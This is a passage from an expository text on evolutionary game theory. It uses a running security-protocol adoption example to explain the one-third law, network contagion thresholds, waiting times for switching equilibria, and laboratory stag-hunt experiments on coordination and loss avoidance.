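If payoffs influence copying only slightly (β close to 0), each lead Δⱼ counts in proportion to the number of terms that contain it, Z − j, so the early stages count most. With this weighting, the average share of other firms that adopt is one third in a large population, compared with one half under equal weighting. A lone adopter is favoured if the benefit at that average share exceeds the cost, so C/B must be below 1/3. Martin Nowak and colleagues published this one-third law in 2004. The exact cut-off is 0.33 for 100 firms and 0.30 for 10.

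The table gives the chances for 100 firms, with a benefit of 10 and β = 0.001. A choice with no advantage or disadvantage would take over in 1 per cent of cases.

| Cost | C/B | Lone adopter converts all | Lone defector converts all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.01% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.97% | 0.88% |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.87% | 0.97% |

At a cost of 4, adoption is risk-dominant, and a lone adopter is more likely to convert a population of defectors than a lone defector is to convert a population of adopters. If rare mistakes keep introducing both, the population will spend more time in universal adoption. Yet a lone adopter is still less likely to take over than it would be by chance alone. The same holds for any threshold between 1/3 and 1/2, because selection against adopters while they are few outweighs the help it gives them later. Risk dominance compares the two probabilities of conversion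 with each other, whereas the one-third law compares the lone adopter's probability with pure chance.

The law holds only if payoffs barely influence copying. With β = 1, a firm that earns 1 more than another passes on its choice 73 per cent of the time. A lone adopter's chance then falls below one in 10²⁰, even at a cost of 3. Firms deciding on a major investment presumably look hard at what it earned for others, so the law is of little use for predicting their choices. It may apply better to choices that people copy mainly for other reasons, such as using an app because their friends do.

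### When outsiders share the benefit

In Pacheco and colleagues' game, unlike in the running example, firms that stay out share the benefit. Groups of N players form at random from a large population. Each contributor pays c. If at least M members contribute, the group multiplies the total contribution by F and splits it equally among all N. If fewer than M contribute, the contributors lose what they paid.

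Suppose three firms can fund a common security service at a cost of 5 each, with a multiplier of 2.4. If two contribute, the pool of 10 grows to 24 and each firm receives 8, so the contributors clear 3 and the outsider clears 8. If all three contribute, each clears 7. When two contributions are enough, a firm therefore wants to contribute if exactly one of the others does, and to stay out if both do. The number required changes the outcome of the replicator dynamic:

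| Contributors required, of three | Share of contributors needed at the start | Where the population ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No share is enough | Nobody contributes |
| 2 | Above 50% | 83% contribute |
| 3 | Above 65% | Everyone contributes |

If only one contributor is required, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, since each 5 paid in returns only 4 to the payer. If two are required, a contribution is worth more when it is needed to meet the requirement, so a mixture of contributors and free riders can be stable. If all three are required, every contribution is needed and nobody can ride free, but cooperation spreads only if a larger share of the population contributes at the start. A larger multiplier can also end free riding. Above 3, a contribution pays for itself once the group has enough contributors, and everyone ends up contributing even when only two are required.

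Contributing spreads less easily in small populations. Pacheco and colleagues calculated whether it spreads or declines when groups of 10 need 5 contributors and the multiplier is 12. In a very large population, or one of 40, contributing spreads once it passes a certain share. In a population of 20, contributors do better than free riders only when they make up about half of the population. In a population of 10, where everyone belongs to the same group, contributors always do worse, because every member receives the same benefit but only contributors give something up.

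This last result depends on imitation. Suppose an industry has only three firms, the service needs all three, and one drops out by mistake. The two remaining contributors lose 5 each and the drop-out gets 0, so an imitator copies the drop-out. If the drop-out instead works out its own best reply, it sees that returning would bring it 7 rather than 0, and goes back.

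## How long does a switch take, and does the network matter?

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends most of its time in the very long run, but not how soon it gets there. If 100 firms all deal with one another and adopting costs 4, universal adoption is stochastically stable, but leaving the old protocol takes 40 simultaneous mistakes. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the average wait for them is about 10⁵² periods. Even if each period lasted only a second, that would be far longer than the age of the universe, which is less than 10¹⁸ seconds.

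| Firms | Simultaneous mistakes needed | Average wait, 1% mistake rate | Average wait, 10% mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 500,000 periods | 80 periods |
| 20 | 8 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 2,400 |
| 50 | 20 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| 100 | 40 | 10⁵² | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The wait grows exponentially with the number of firms, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. With the original cost of 6 and a mistake rate of 1 per cent, the 100 firms would take about 10⁹⁴ periods to leave the old protocol.

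Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in a large population whose members all meet one another. A big industry that starts with the old protocol will keep using it for any practical length of time, even if the new one is stochastically stable. But Ellison also found that play can reach the stochastically stable outcome quickly if players deal only with a few neighbours.

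### Firms on a ring

If the 100 firms are arranged in a circle and each deals only with its two neighbours, an adopter's benefit is 10 times the share of those neighbours that have adopted.

| Neighbours that have adopted | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to an adopter, cost 4 (C/B = 0.4) | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| Payoff to an adopter, cost 6 (C/B = 0.6) | −6 | −1 | 4 |

At a cost of 4, one adopting neighbour is enough to make adoption worthwhile. If two adjacent firms adopt by mistake, each has a reason to keep the new standard, and the firms on either side have a reason to join them. The cluster grows by two firms per period and covers the circle in 49 periods. With a mistake rate of 1 per cent, two adjacent firms adopt by mistake in the same period about once in 100 periods, so the whole switch takes about 150 periods instead of 10⁵². If firms revise one at a time, a single mistaken adopter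 has a two-in-three chance of starting the spread, because either of its neighbours may revise before it does.

At a cost of 6, the same two adopters lose 1 each and return to the old protocol. A longer cluster shrinks from both ends, so ten adjacent adopters have all switched back after five periods. Defection now spreads as easily as adoption did before. If all 100 firms have adopted and two neighbours defect by mistake, the firms next to them lose money and leave, and the new protocol disappears within 49 periods. The ring therefore makes the risk-dominant outcome arrive faster, whether or not it is the better one.

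### How far adoption can spread without further mistakes

*Contagion* (Morris, 2000) studies the same kind of spread on networks of any shape. The population is infinite, each player has a limited number of neighbours, and a player adopts if at least a share q of those neighbours have adopted. In the running example, q is C/B. The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which adoption can spread from some finite group to everybody when each player chooses its best reply.

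| Network | Contagion threshold |
|---|---|
| Line, one neighbour on each side | 1/2 |
| Grid, eight surrounding neighbours | 3/8 |
| Hierarchy, one superior and two subordinates each | 1/3 |
| Grid, four nearest neighbours | 1/4 |
| Chain of three-firm groups, each firm linked to its own group and to one firm in each adjacent group | 1/4 |

Adoption with a C/B of 0.4 can therefore spread along the line but not through any of the other four networks.

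No network has a contagion threshold above one half. If q is above one half, each firm that joins has more links to earlier adopters than to firms still outside, so each adoption reduces the number of links between adopters and non-adopters by at least one. That number starts out finite, so the spread must stop. In the running example, where C/B is 0.6, no finite group of pioneers can convert an infinite market by example alone, whatever the network looks like.

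The same count applies to a finite market. When C/B is above one half, a group of pioneers can win over at most as many firms as it has links to outsiders. A cluster on a ring has only two such links, so it can win over at most two more firms. On a star, where 99 firms each deal only with one hub, the hub can win over all 99. Once it adopts, each of them has an adopter as its only partner and gains by following, even at a cost of 9.

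### Groups that block adoption and groups that shelter it

Morris calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. At a C/B of 0.4, a group of old-protocol users never adopts if every member has more than 60 per cent of its links inside the group, even if everybody outside adopts. Morris proves that only cohesive groups like this can prevent contagion, the spread of adoption from a finite set of first adopters to the whole network.

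A tightly knit group can also protect adopters. In the chain of three-firm groups, each firm has four partners, two in its own group and one in each adjacent group. At a cost of 4, a group that adopts together keeps the new standard, because half of each member's partners have adopted and each member earns 1. Adoption doesn't spread to the adjacent groups, where each firm has at most one adopter among its four partners and would lose 1.50 by switching. At a cost of 6, a single group abandons the standard, but two adjacent groups that adopt together keep it, because three of each firm's four partners have adopted and each firm earns 1.50.

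So identical firms can settle into partial adoption. Van Damme and Carlsson's proof that they can't assumes that all firms see the same number of adopters, which isn't true when each firm has its own partners. Morris shows that if the number of firms within k steps of any firm does not grow exponentially with k, partial adoption can be an equilibrium for every C/B between the contagion threshold and one minus that threshold. On the four-neighbour grid, that range is 0.25 to 0.75.

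These thresholds assume that adoption starts from one finite group. If a small random share of all firms adopts initially instead, some will happen to be in favourable places. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi that suggests adoption would then spread over the four-neighbour grid at any C/B below one half.

### Why geographic networks are fast and highly connected ones slow

Diseases spread quickly through networks with many long-distance links, since one contact can be enough for infection, but those links don't necessarily speed up adoption when people need several partners to have adopted first. Morris explains that a behaviour that spreads fast at first reaches players who interact little with one another, so they can't support its further spread.

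Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, turned this into a formula for the waiting time when players occasionally make mistakes. For any order in which firms might adopt one after another, the formula takes the number of links between adopters and non-adopters at each stage and subtracts a bonus for each adopter. In the running example, the bonus is (1 − 2C/B) times the firm's number of partners, so it is positive only when adoption is risk-dominant. The highest value along the way is the barrier for that order, and Γ is the lowest barrier across all orders. The wait grows like e^(2βΓ), where a higher β means rarer mistakes. Strictly, the formula uses the part of the network that is hardest to convert, because a highly connected group with few outside ties can delay the last stage.

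With C/B = 0.4 again, the barrier on the ring is 1.6 however many firms there are, because a cluster of adopters always has two links to outsiders and each adopter brings a bonus of 0.4. If all 100 firms deal with one another, the barrier is 1,608, which the population reaches when 40 firms have adopted. Part of the difference is that each firm has 99 partners instead of two. Per partner, the barrier is still only 0.8 on the ring but about 16 when all firms are connected, and only the latter grows with the population.

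Switching is fast on a grid for a similar reason. If each firm has four neighbours, a square block of adopters with L firms on each side has 4L boundary links, while its bonus grows with its area, L².

| Side of the square block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary links minus bonus | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0 | −4.8 |

Once a block of adopters is large enough, it grows easily. If one player next to a flat edge adopts by mistake, its neighbours along that edge gain a second adopting partner and switch too, until the whole row fills in. Physicists call this process nucleation, and crystals grow from a seed in the same way.

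In a random network, by contrast, almost any group of firms has many outside links, so the barrier grows with the population. Montanari and Saberi find that the wait grows exponentially with the number of firms, provided C/B is above 1 divided by the number of partners each firm has, or 0.25 with four partners. They get the same result for geographic networks with enough long-distance links. The wait therefore depends on how many links lead out of a group, not on how many partners a firm has.

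Close-knit groups can make a switch fast even if adoption can't spread from one group to another. Morris credits this point to Young. Suppose the 100 firms form ten groups of ten, and each firm deals only with its own group. At a cost of 4 and a mistake rate of 10 per cent, a group switches after about 80 periods on average, and all ten groups have switched after about 230. If the 100 firms all dealt with one another, the wait would be 3 × 10¹⁴ periods.

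### When every network is fast

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that adoption can be fast on any network of any size. Their firms review their choices at random times and adopt with a probability that rises smoothly with the share x of their partners that have adopted. In the running example, the probability is

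1 / (1 + e^(−β(xB/C − 1))).

Suppose there is enough noise that a firm with no adopting partners still adopts in 5 per cent of its reviews. The table shows how likely a firm is to adopt as more of its partners do.

| Share of partners that have adopted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C/B = 0.35 | 5.0% | 10.9% | 22.1% | 39.6% | 77.9% |
| C/B = 0.4 | 5.0% | 9.9% | 18.7% | 32.4% | 67.6% |
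| C/B = 0.6 | 5.0% | 7.9% | 12.3% | 18.7% | 38.0% |

At 0.35, the chance of adopting is always above the share of firms that have adopted, so the number of adopters tends to grow at every stage until at least half have adopted. At 0.4, the chance falls just below that share, and a large market in which every firm deals with every other stalls at about 10 per cent adoption. At 0.6, such a market stalls at about 7 per cent.

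On a network, some firms may see many adopters while others see none. Kreindler and Young show that if the payoff gain is large enough, the expected number of adopters still rises under the least favourable arrangement. They measure the gain by how far the loss from leaving joint adoption exceeds the loss from leaving joint defection, as a proportion of the latter. For the two firms, this works out as B/C − 2. With an error rate of at least 5 per cent, a gain above 0.83 is enough, which means a C/B below about 0.35. The less noise there is, the larger the gain has to be:

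| Chance of adopting with no adopting partners | C/B below which any network is fast |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.12 |
| 5% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.43 |

A switch can be quick. At a C/B of 0.25 and an error rate of 5 per cent, firms need at most 55 reviews each, on average, before adopters make up half the market, with each firm weighted by its number of partners. In Kreindler and Young's example, people reconsider which communication technology to use once a week and initially make a mistake one time in ten. A new technology twice as good as the old one becomes widespread within seven months, whatever the network.

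This is consistent with Montanari and Saberi, who keep the payoffs fixed and let mistakes become extremely rare, while Kreindler and Young keep the mistakes and require a large gain. At a C/B of 0.4 with rare mistakes, the switch can take months or longer than any industry lasts, depending on the network. At 0.25 with frequent mistakes, the network matters much less. Neither result applies to the running example, which has a C/B of 0.6, because both require adoption to be risk-dominant.

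The remaining disagreement is about how much noise to expect. Kreindler and Young's noise includes deliberate experiments and private reasons for adopting, so 5 per cent may be realistic for a free app. That rate is harder to believe for a costly security protocol that none of a firm's partners use. Firms in their model can also drop the technology at the next review, but a firm that has spent 6 on a migration can't do so without losing the money.

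Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, extended the result to networks that change over time, to one-way influence and to several competing innovations. They count firms equally, whereas under Kreindler and Young's weighting a star network reaches half the market as soon as its hub adopts. Their result requires that, for every share x below 1, a firm's chance of adopting when a share x of its partners have adopted exceeds x times its chance when all of them have. This condition fails when the innovation's own advantage is small compared with the benefit of matching others, or when there is too little noise. Because the result is more general, its upper limit on the wait is looser. With an error rate of 5 per cent, that limit is never below 144 reviews per firm.

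Arieli and colleagues also show that when the condition fails, the speed of the switch depends heavily on the network. If all firms have the same number of partners and the chance of adopting falls below the share of adopters at some level of adoption, the wait to reach that level grows exponentially with the number of partners. On a star, the switch is fast even then. With an error rate of 5 per cent, the hub adopts by mistake after 20 reviews on average, and most of the others follow. But the hub will eventually abandon the standard by mistake, and they will follow it again. Adoption lasts much longer in large networks where every firm has the same number of partners, for a time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

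### Recent simulations

*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), a paper on how groups abandon a status quo, states the common ground of this research, which is that the noise, the payoff gain and the network together determine whether change is rapid at any population size. Other recent papers change the rules by which players choose, and some find that change is rapid on different networks.

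Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, simulated 30 players who make best replies without mistakes. The time they took to settle rose with the average number of steps between players, so stretched-out networks were slow. Settling here means reaching any equilibrium, including one in which everybody keeps the old convention or the population stays divided, so the result doesn't test Montanari and Saberi's claim. A network can have very many equilibria. If seven hubs form a chain, with four followers for each hub at the ends and three for each of the others, the 30 players have 128 equilibria at any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, since each hub and its followers can keep either convention.

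Long-distance links do help in some models. *When a Few Misfits Trigger Digital Adoption Cascades* (Almirall, Willmott and Cortés, 2026) simulated 1,000 firms with four partners each, and about three firms were digital at the start. Under its main rule, a firm goes digital if enough of the partners that outperform it are digital. Rapid, market-wide adoption became likely only once about 41 per cent of the links had moved from near neighbours to random firms. When firms instead copied what was common among all their partners, adoption never took off, and the typical run ended with about 1 per cent of firms digital.

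The result differs from Montanari and Saberi's for two reasons. Few partners outperform a given firm, so one successful digital partner is often enough to make it adopt, and a behaviour that needs only one example spreads much as a disease does. Digital firms also grow about ten times as fast as the others even if nobody else is digital, so a lone adopter doesn't lose and the game isn't a stag hunt. When Almirall and colleagues gave firms more partners, adoption needed several successful examples. When they required at least two, adoption spread only if the first adopters were clustered.

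In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) modelled a population in which a minority never gives up the new convention and moves around the network by swapping places with its neighbours, while everyone else copies the local majority. In most of their settings, the minority eventually converted the whole population, and movement sped this up more than anything else. Complete conversion is partly built into the model, because the committed players make a return to the old convention impossible, while nothing disturbs the new one once everybody uses it. The time conversion takes is therefore the more informative result.

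All these predictions depend on how people respond to their neighbours. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play a stag hunt in the laboratory. Tightly clustered groups reached the better outcome no more often than randomly linked ones. Simulations had predicted that clustering would help, but the players did not simply make best replies to their neighbours' last choices.

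## What do people do in laboratory stag hunts?

Economists have studied how people play coordination games since about 1990, by paying volunteers, mostly students, to take part for small sums.

### Large groups and the worst equilibrium

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an "effort" from 1 to 7. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. They could not talk, and after each round they learned only the group's lowest effort.

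| Own effort | Lowest effort in the group is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

This is a stag hunt with seven effort levels instead of two. Everyone choosing the same level is a strict equilibrium, whichever level it is, and everyone does best when all choose 7. The game resembles a security system that is only as strong as its weakest participant.

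Crawford (1991) summarises the results in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. The students' first choices varied widely and then fell. Within ten rounds 72 per cent had reached effort 1, and it was the most common choice in every session. The students did understand the game, since 84 per cent chose 7 at once when the experimenters made effort free, and 96 per cent did so by the fifth round. But although they had just coordinated on the best outcome, the same people's choices fell even faster than before when the 10-cent cost came back, and 84 per cent were at effort 1 within five rounds.

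Pairs behaved differently with the same payoffs. When two students stayed together, 90 per cent reached effort 7 within seven rounds. When the experimenters reshuffled the pairs every round, choices changed without a clear trend.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap. Raising your effort by one step gains you 10 cents if everyone else is at or above the new level and loses you 10 cents otherwise, so it raises your expected earnings if the chance that they all are is above one half. With one partner, you need to be more than 50 per cent sure of that person. With 14 others who choose independently, you need to be more than about 95 per cent sure of each of them. The global game and Harsanyi and Selten's procedure both predict this difference, and the Nash product doesn't. Students in fixed pairs could also choose 7 for a round or two to show their partner where to go, an advantage that no static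 theory covers. Crawford thinks that only students in fixed pairs tried to influence later choices this way.

Van Huyck and colleagues also ran a version in which pay depended on the median effort in a group of nine, with a penalty for being far from it. Because the median was used, one careless player couldn't drag the group down. With three minor exceptions, the groups settled within five or ten rounds on whatever the median was in the first round. A standard that needs most firms, but not all, may therefore be less likely to collapse but more dependent on how many firms adopt it at first.

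### How sure people need to be

Dal Bó and colleagues collected data from eight earlier experiments on two-player stag hunts, with 970 participants. Players could not talk beforehand, and they changed partners between rounds. In five of the payoff versions, the safe choice paid the same whatever the partner did, as staying with the old protocol does in the running example. The table orders these five by adoption threshold.

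| Adoption threshold | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 90 | 90 | 110 | 80 |
| Chose stag in round 1 | 90% | 69% | 73% | 60% | 41% |
| Chose stag in round 8 | 100% | 90% | 53% | 56% | 13% |
| Range across sessions in round 8 | 100% | 70–100% | 36–69% | 0–100% | 0–50% |

The running example's threshold of 0.6 falls in the gap where the share of stag hunters drops from 90 per cent to about half. Theories that always select the same equilibrium, such as payoff dominance or risk dominance, predict these results poorly. Under payoff dominance every figure would be close to 100, and under risk dominance the last three columns would be close to zero. Yet about half the players still hunted stag at a threshold of 0.75, where at least one session reached 100 per cent and another reached zero. Two groups of ten people with identical rules and payoffs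 can therefore reach opposite equilibria, as the replicator dynamic predicts for populations that start on opposite sides of the threshold.

Players also grew less hopeful as they played, at least where the threshold was high. When it was 0.8, the share choosing stag fell from 41 to 13 per cent in seven rounds.

Earlier authors drew contradictory conclusions from different parts of this evidence, partly because their thresholds differed. Cooper and colleagues, who ran the first stag hunt experiment in 1992 with a threshold of 0.8, wrote that coordination failures always occur. Schmidt and colleagues, whose thresholds were mostly lower, found that players picked the better equilibrium more often than not. Differences in design also contributed, since groups with a threshold of 0.8 hunted stag more when the same two people could expect to meet more often.

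Because most of the old experiments had thresholds between 0.67 and 0.8, Dal Bó and colleagues ran a new one. Students at Brown University played sixteen stag hunts side by side on one screen for fifteen rounds, never meeting the same partner twice. Joint stag hunting always paid 90 points and joint hare hunting 60, while the payoffs for a mismatch varied. One randomly drawn game counted for money, at $35 per 100 points. These are eight of the sixteen:

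| Adoption threshold | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose stag in round 1 | 84% | 74% | 63% | 73% | 59% | 43% | 60% | 40% |
| Chose stag in round 15 | 97% | 80% | 57% | 84% | 40% | 19% | 50% | 9% |

A lower threshold generally brought more stag hunting, and the relationship strengthened as players gained experience. But hunting stag was risk-dominant in the game with a threshold of 0.47, and 60 per cent of the players had abandoned it by the end. In the game at 0.43, one session finished above 90 per cent stag and another fell below 20. So risk dominance is not sufficient for people to reach the better outcome, and the older data show that it isn't necessary either. The size of the basin of attraction of stag, which in a two-player game is one minus the threshold, predicts behaviour imperfectly. In the new experiment it mattered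 a lot when stag was risk-dominant and hardly at all when it wasn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette had found the same pattern in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which Skyrms showed can turn into stag hunts.

The game at 0.8 is the exception, perhaps because a mismatch lowers payoffs so little that players had little reason to correct a wrong choice. A player who leaves joint stag hunting gets 85 instead of 90, and one who hunts stag alone gets 40 instead of 60.

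The setting mattered more than Dal Bó and colleagues had expected. When students played a game with a threshold of 0.62 alongside fifteen others, 20 per cent were choosing stag by the end, but when other students played only that game, round after round, stag hunting rose to high levels with experience. The researchers suspected that complexity explained the difference, so they expanded the single game to five choices with five equilibria, but this had no effect. They then considered whether players carry over expectations from the other games on the screen. The percentages in these tables can't be applied directly to an industry.

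Even when one equilibrium is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, some people don't choose it. In *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, only half the participants chose it.

### When being wrong costs little

The adoption threshold determines which choice is better for a player, but not how much better. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) varied the reward for making the better choice across three games with the same threshold. In each game, a player should hunt stag only if at least 80 per cent sure that the partner will too.

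| | Strong incentive | Medium | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Hunts stag alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hunts hare, partner hunts stag | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Both hunt hare | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Chose stag in round 8 | 31% | 55% | 71% |

Suppose you think there is a 70 per cent chance that your partner will hunt stag. Hare is then the better choice in all three games, by 5 points in the strongest version and by 1.5 in the weakest. Players responded to that difference. The weaker the incentive, the fewer of them gave up on stag, although the threshold never changed. (The last row comes from the data that Dal Bó and colleagues assembled, and the 71 per cent includes a later rerun of the same game.)

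This fits learning models with payoff-dependent noise, such as Kreindler and Young's, better than models in which players always make the best reply.

The follow-up study *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* disputes this interpretation because the incentive was not the only thing that changed between the three games. Hare's payoff ranges from 35 to 40 in the game with the strongest incentive and from 12 to 42 in the game with the weakest, so hare is much safer in the first. When the study kept the spread of hare's payoffs constant relative to stag's, a stronger incentive had no effect on how often people chose each action. When it kept the incentive constant and made hare's payoffs relatively steadier, many more players chose hare. If this is right, an old technology whose value doesn't depend on what others choose has an attraction that the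 threshold doesn't measure, because its payoff has no spread.

### Choosing between technologies

A few experiments present the choice as one between products. In *Technology adoption in markets with network effects*, Keser, Suleymanova and Wey (2012) had participants choose between technologies A and B, both of which gain value as more people use them. Everyone is better off if all use B than if all use A. They define a technology's critical mass as the smallest share of users at which it becomes the best choice for everybody else, and they show that the technology with the smaller critical mass is the risk-dominant one.

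For instance, let A be worth 4 to a lone user plus 6 times its share of users, and B be worth 1 plus 10 times its share. If everyone uses B, each person gets 11, compared with 10 if everyone uses A. But B is the better choice only once about 56 per cent of people use it, while A needs only about 44 per cent. A is the safer technology, mostly because it is worth more to a lone user.

Keser and colleagues found that both payoff dominance and risk dominance helped to explain participants' choices. They also concluded that a technology's value to a lone user can stand in for its critical mass as a measure of risk. This is useful because a buyer can usually judge what a product does without a network but can only guess at its critical mass.

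*Adoption of a New Payment Method* (2017), which Arifovic, Duffy and Jiang (2023) later developed into a journal article, is closer to the running example because adopters pay a cost up front. Buyers and sellers can trade with cash or with a new electronic method that is cheaper for both in every transaction, but sellers must pay a fixed fee to accept it. The model has one equilibrium in which nobody uses the new method and another, better for society, in which it replaces cash entirely. In the laboratory, when the fee was low, both buyers and sellers took up the new method very quickly. When the fee was high enough, sellers gradually learned to refuse it and trade went back to cash.

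In the second of these results, many sellers paid the high fee at first and then stopped, much as the stag hunters at a threshold of 0.8 began with some hope and lost it. Participants in these experiments start without a history, whereas a real payment method enters a market where everybody already uses cash.

An established network strongly influences which technology people buy. In *Experimental Evidence on Product Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (2003), some buyers chose between two technologies before others did. When the early buyers had built a strong network for one technology, over 80 per cent of later buyers chose it too, even though it usually cost more.

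History can also favour the better outcome. Cooper and Van Huyck (2017) had people play a long series of similar but not identical stag hunts. When a convention emerged, the group converged on the payoff-dominant equilibrium, replicating a 2000 result by Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio. Firms that have already moved together to several shared standards may have learned something about one another that firms facing their first have not.

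### Does the fear of losing money matter in itself?

Subtracting the same amount from every payoff does not change the threshold, but people may behave differently if the subtraction turns a gain into a loss. Rydval and Ortmann, in *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, tested this on students in Prague with four versions of one stag hunt. In each version, a player should hunt stag only if more than 57 per cent sure that the partner will too. Payoffs are in Czech koruna, about 30 to the dollar at the time.

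| Version | Both hunt stag | Hunts stag alone | Hunts hare | Chose stag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | 10 | 50 | 48.0% |
| Original minus 60 | 20 | −50 | −10 | 58.2% |
| Three times the original | 240 | 30 | 150 | 47.5% |
| Three times the original, minus 180 | 60 | −150 | −30 | 47.5% |

When hare meant a certain loss of 10, about ten percentage points more students hunted stag. Rydval and Ortmann call this loss avoidance, meaning that people avoid an option that is sure to lose money and expect others to avoid it too. The effect disappeared when the stakes tripled, which they attribute to players fearing the possible loss of 150 from stag as much as they disliked the certain loss of 30 from hare.

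These students played each game once, without learning what anyone else had done, and around 70 per cent of them made the same choice in any two games the study compared. The losses were also not very real, because each player drawn for payment received a starting sum and only two ended up owing money. One of them never came to pay, and the experimenters let the other decide whether to.

In technology adoption, usually only a firm that switches can lose money. Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda, in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, tested whether players avoid a choice that is certain to lose money and whether they avoid one that only might. They used three stag hunts that were identical except for the level of payoffs. They could hardly detect any difference between the games in the first round, but differences grew as play went on, and the significant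 ones were in the directions that the two kinds of loss avoidance predict.

So an investment that can be lost probably deters people a little more than C/B implies. How much more depends largely on what the firm counts as a loss. A manager who has already budgeted 6 for the migration may treat it as gone, while one who must explain a write-off next year will still count it as a loss. And if the old system has begun to lose money, the same aversion to losses pushes the firm toward migrating.

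Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, let groups settle on an inefficient equilibrium, then charged everyone a fee to play that was large enough to make the old equilibrium lose money. The groups moved to better equilibria. Coordination improved even when the fee was compulsory, so the effect did not depend on players signaling, by choosing to pay, that they expected to earn the fee back. The fee did not change the payoff differences between effort levels, so the improvement must have come from what players expected of one another. Rydval and Ortmann add that the compulsory fee worked in a game that depended on the group's median, but failed in one that depended on its minimum.

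### Can a quarter of the group change a convention?

In all of these experiments, each player was free to choose either option every time, but other researchers have planted people who stick to one choice. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola and colleagues had groups of 20 to 30 people develop a shared name for a picture of a face. Members met in pairs, earned money when both gave the same name and lost some when they didn't. Once a name had taken hold, confederates of the experimenters began to insist on a different one. Small minorities had no lasting effect, but those that reached about a quarter of the group overturned the convention. Shymanski and colleagues put the usual estimate of the tipping point in this literature at 20 to 30 per cent.

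The figure has become popular with people who want to start movements, but it would be a mistake to tell ten firms that three determined ones are enough to make the others switch.

The two names are equally good, so this is pure coordination. The only risk in switching is a mismatch with the next partner, which could also happen by keeping the old name, so the threshold is one half. A committed minority of about a quarter can still be enough because people judge from their own recent encounters, and some happen to meet the new name more often than others do. They switch, which makes the new name more common for everybody else. If each uncommitted person in a large group gives whichever name was more common among their last 12 partners, and flips a coin if there was a tie, a committed minority of about 24 per cent is enough to tip the whole group.

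If the new option has a cost, with C/B at 0.6, a firm that looks at its last 12 partners moves only if at least 8 of them had adopted. By the same calculation, the committed minority must then be about 38 per cent. If firms look at the whole market instead of a small sample, chance encounters no longer help, and the committed share must reach 60 per cent.

Someone also has to bear the cost of commitment. Centola's confederates worked for the experimenters and could not go bankrupt, but committed firms that make up 38 per cent of the market each lose about 2.2 for as long as nobody joins them.

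Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) used no confederates in *Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments*. Participants' preferences shifted gradually until a behaviour that had once suited most of them suited hardly anyone, but each still faced a penalty for acting differently from the others. A model in which people weigh the benefit of leaving the norm against that penalty correctly predicted, in 96 per cent of cases, whether a group would abandon the harmful norm. Groups often kept it. This happened even when members could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. The first people to abandon the norm tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity.

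This result applies to technology adoption better than the figure of a quarter does, because the model is about thresholds and its prediction changes with the payoffs. Still, a participant who breaks with the norm too early loses out for one round and can then return to it, whereas a firm that migrates too early can't get its 6 back.

### Do human mistakes look like random noise?

The long-run predictions of the evolutionary models depend on how people err. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of noise in coordination games*, studied these mistakes in data from a laboratory experiment on coordination in networks. They counted a choice as a deviation if it was not the best reply to what the player's neighbours had just done. About 96 per cent of choices were best replies. Players deviated less often when doing so would lose them more money, and some deviated much more than others. The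 deviations showed little sign of clustering in time or in one part of the network. They also depended on what players had recently earned, in ways that resembled trial and error.

A uniform mistake rate describes people poorly, though the average rate of 4 per cent is close to the 5 per cent at which Kreindler and Young's theorem guarantees fast adoption for a C/B below about 0.35. For a new technology, however, the relevant rate is the chance that somebody adopts when none of their partners have. That deviation loses a player more than any other in the running example, so it should be rarer than average. The trial-and-error pattern could partly make up for this if players who are stuck with poor earnings experiment more, which is the kind of asymmetry that Bergin and Lipman used to reverse the prediction.

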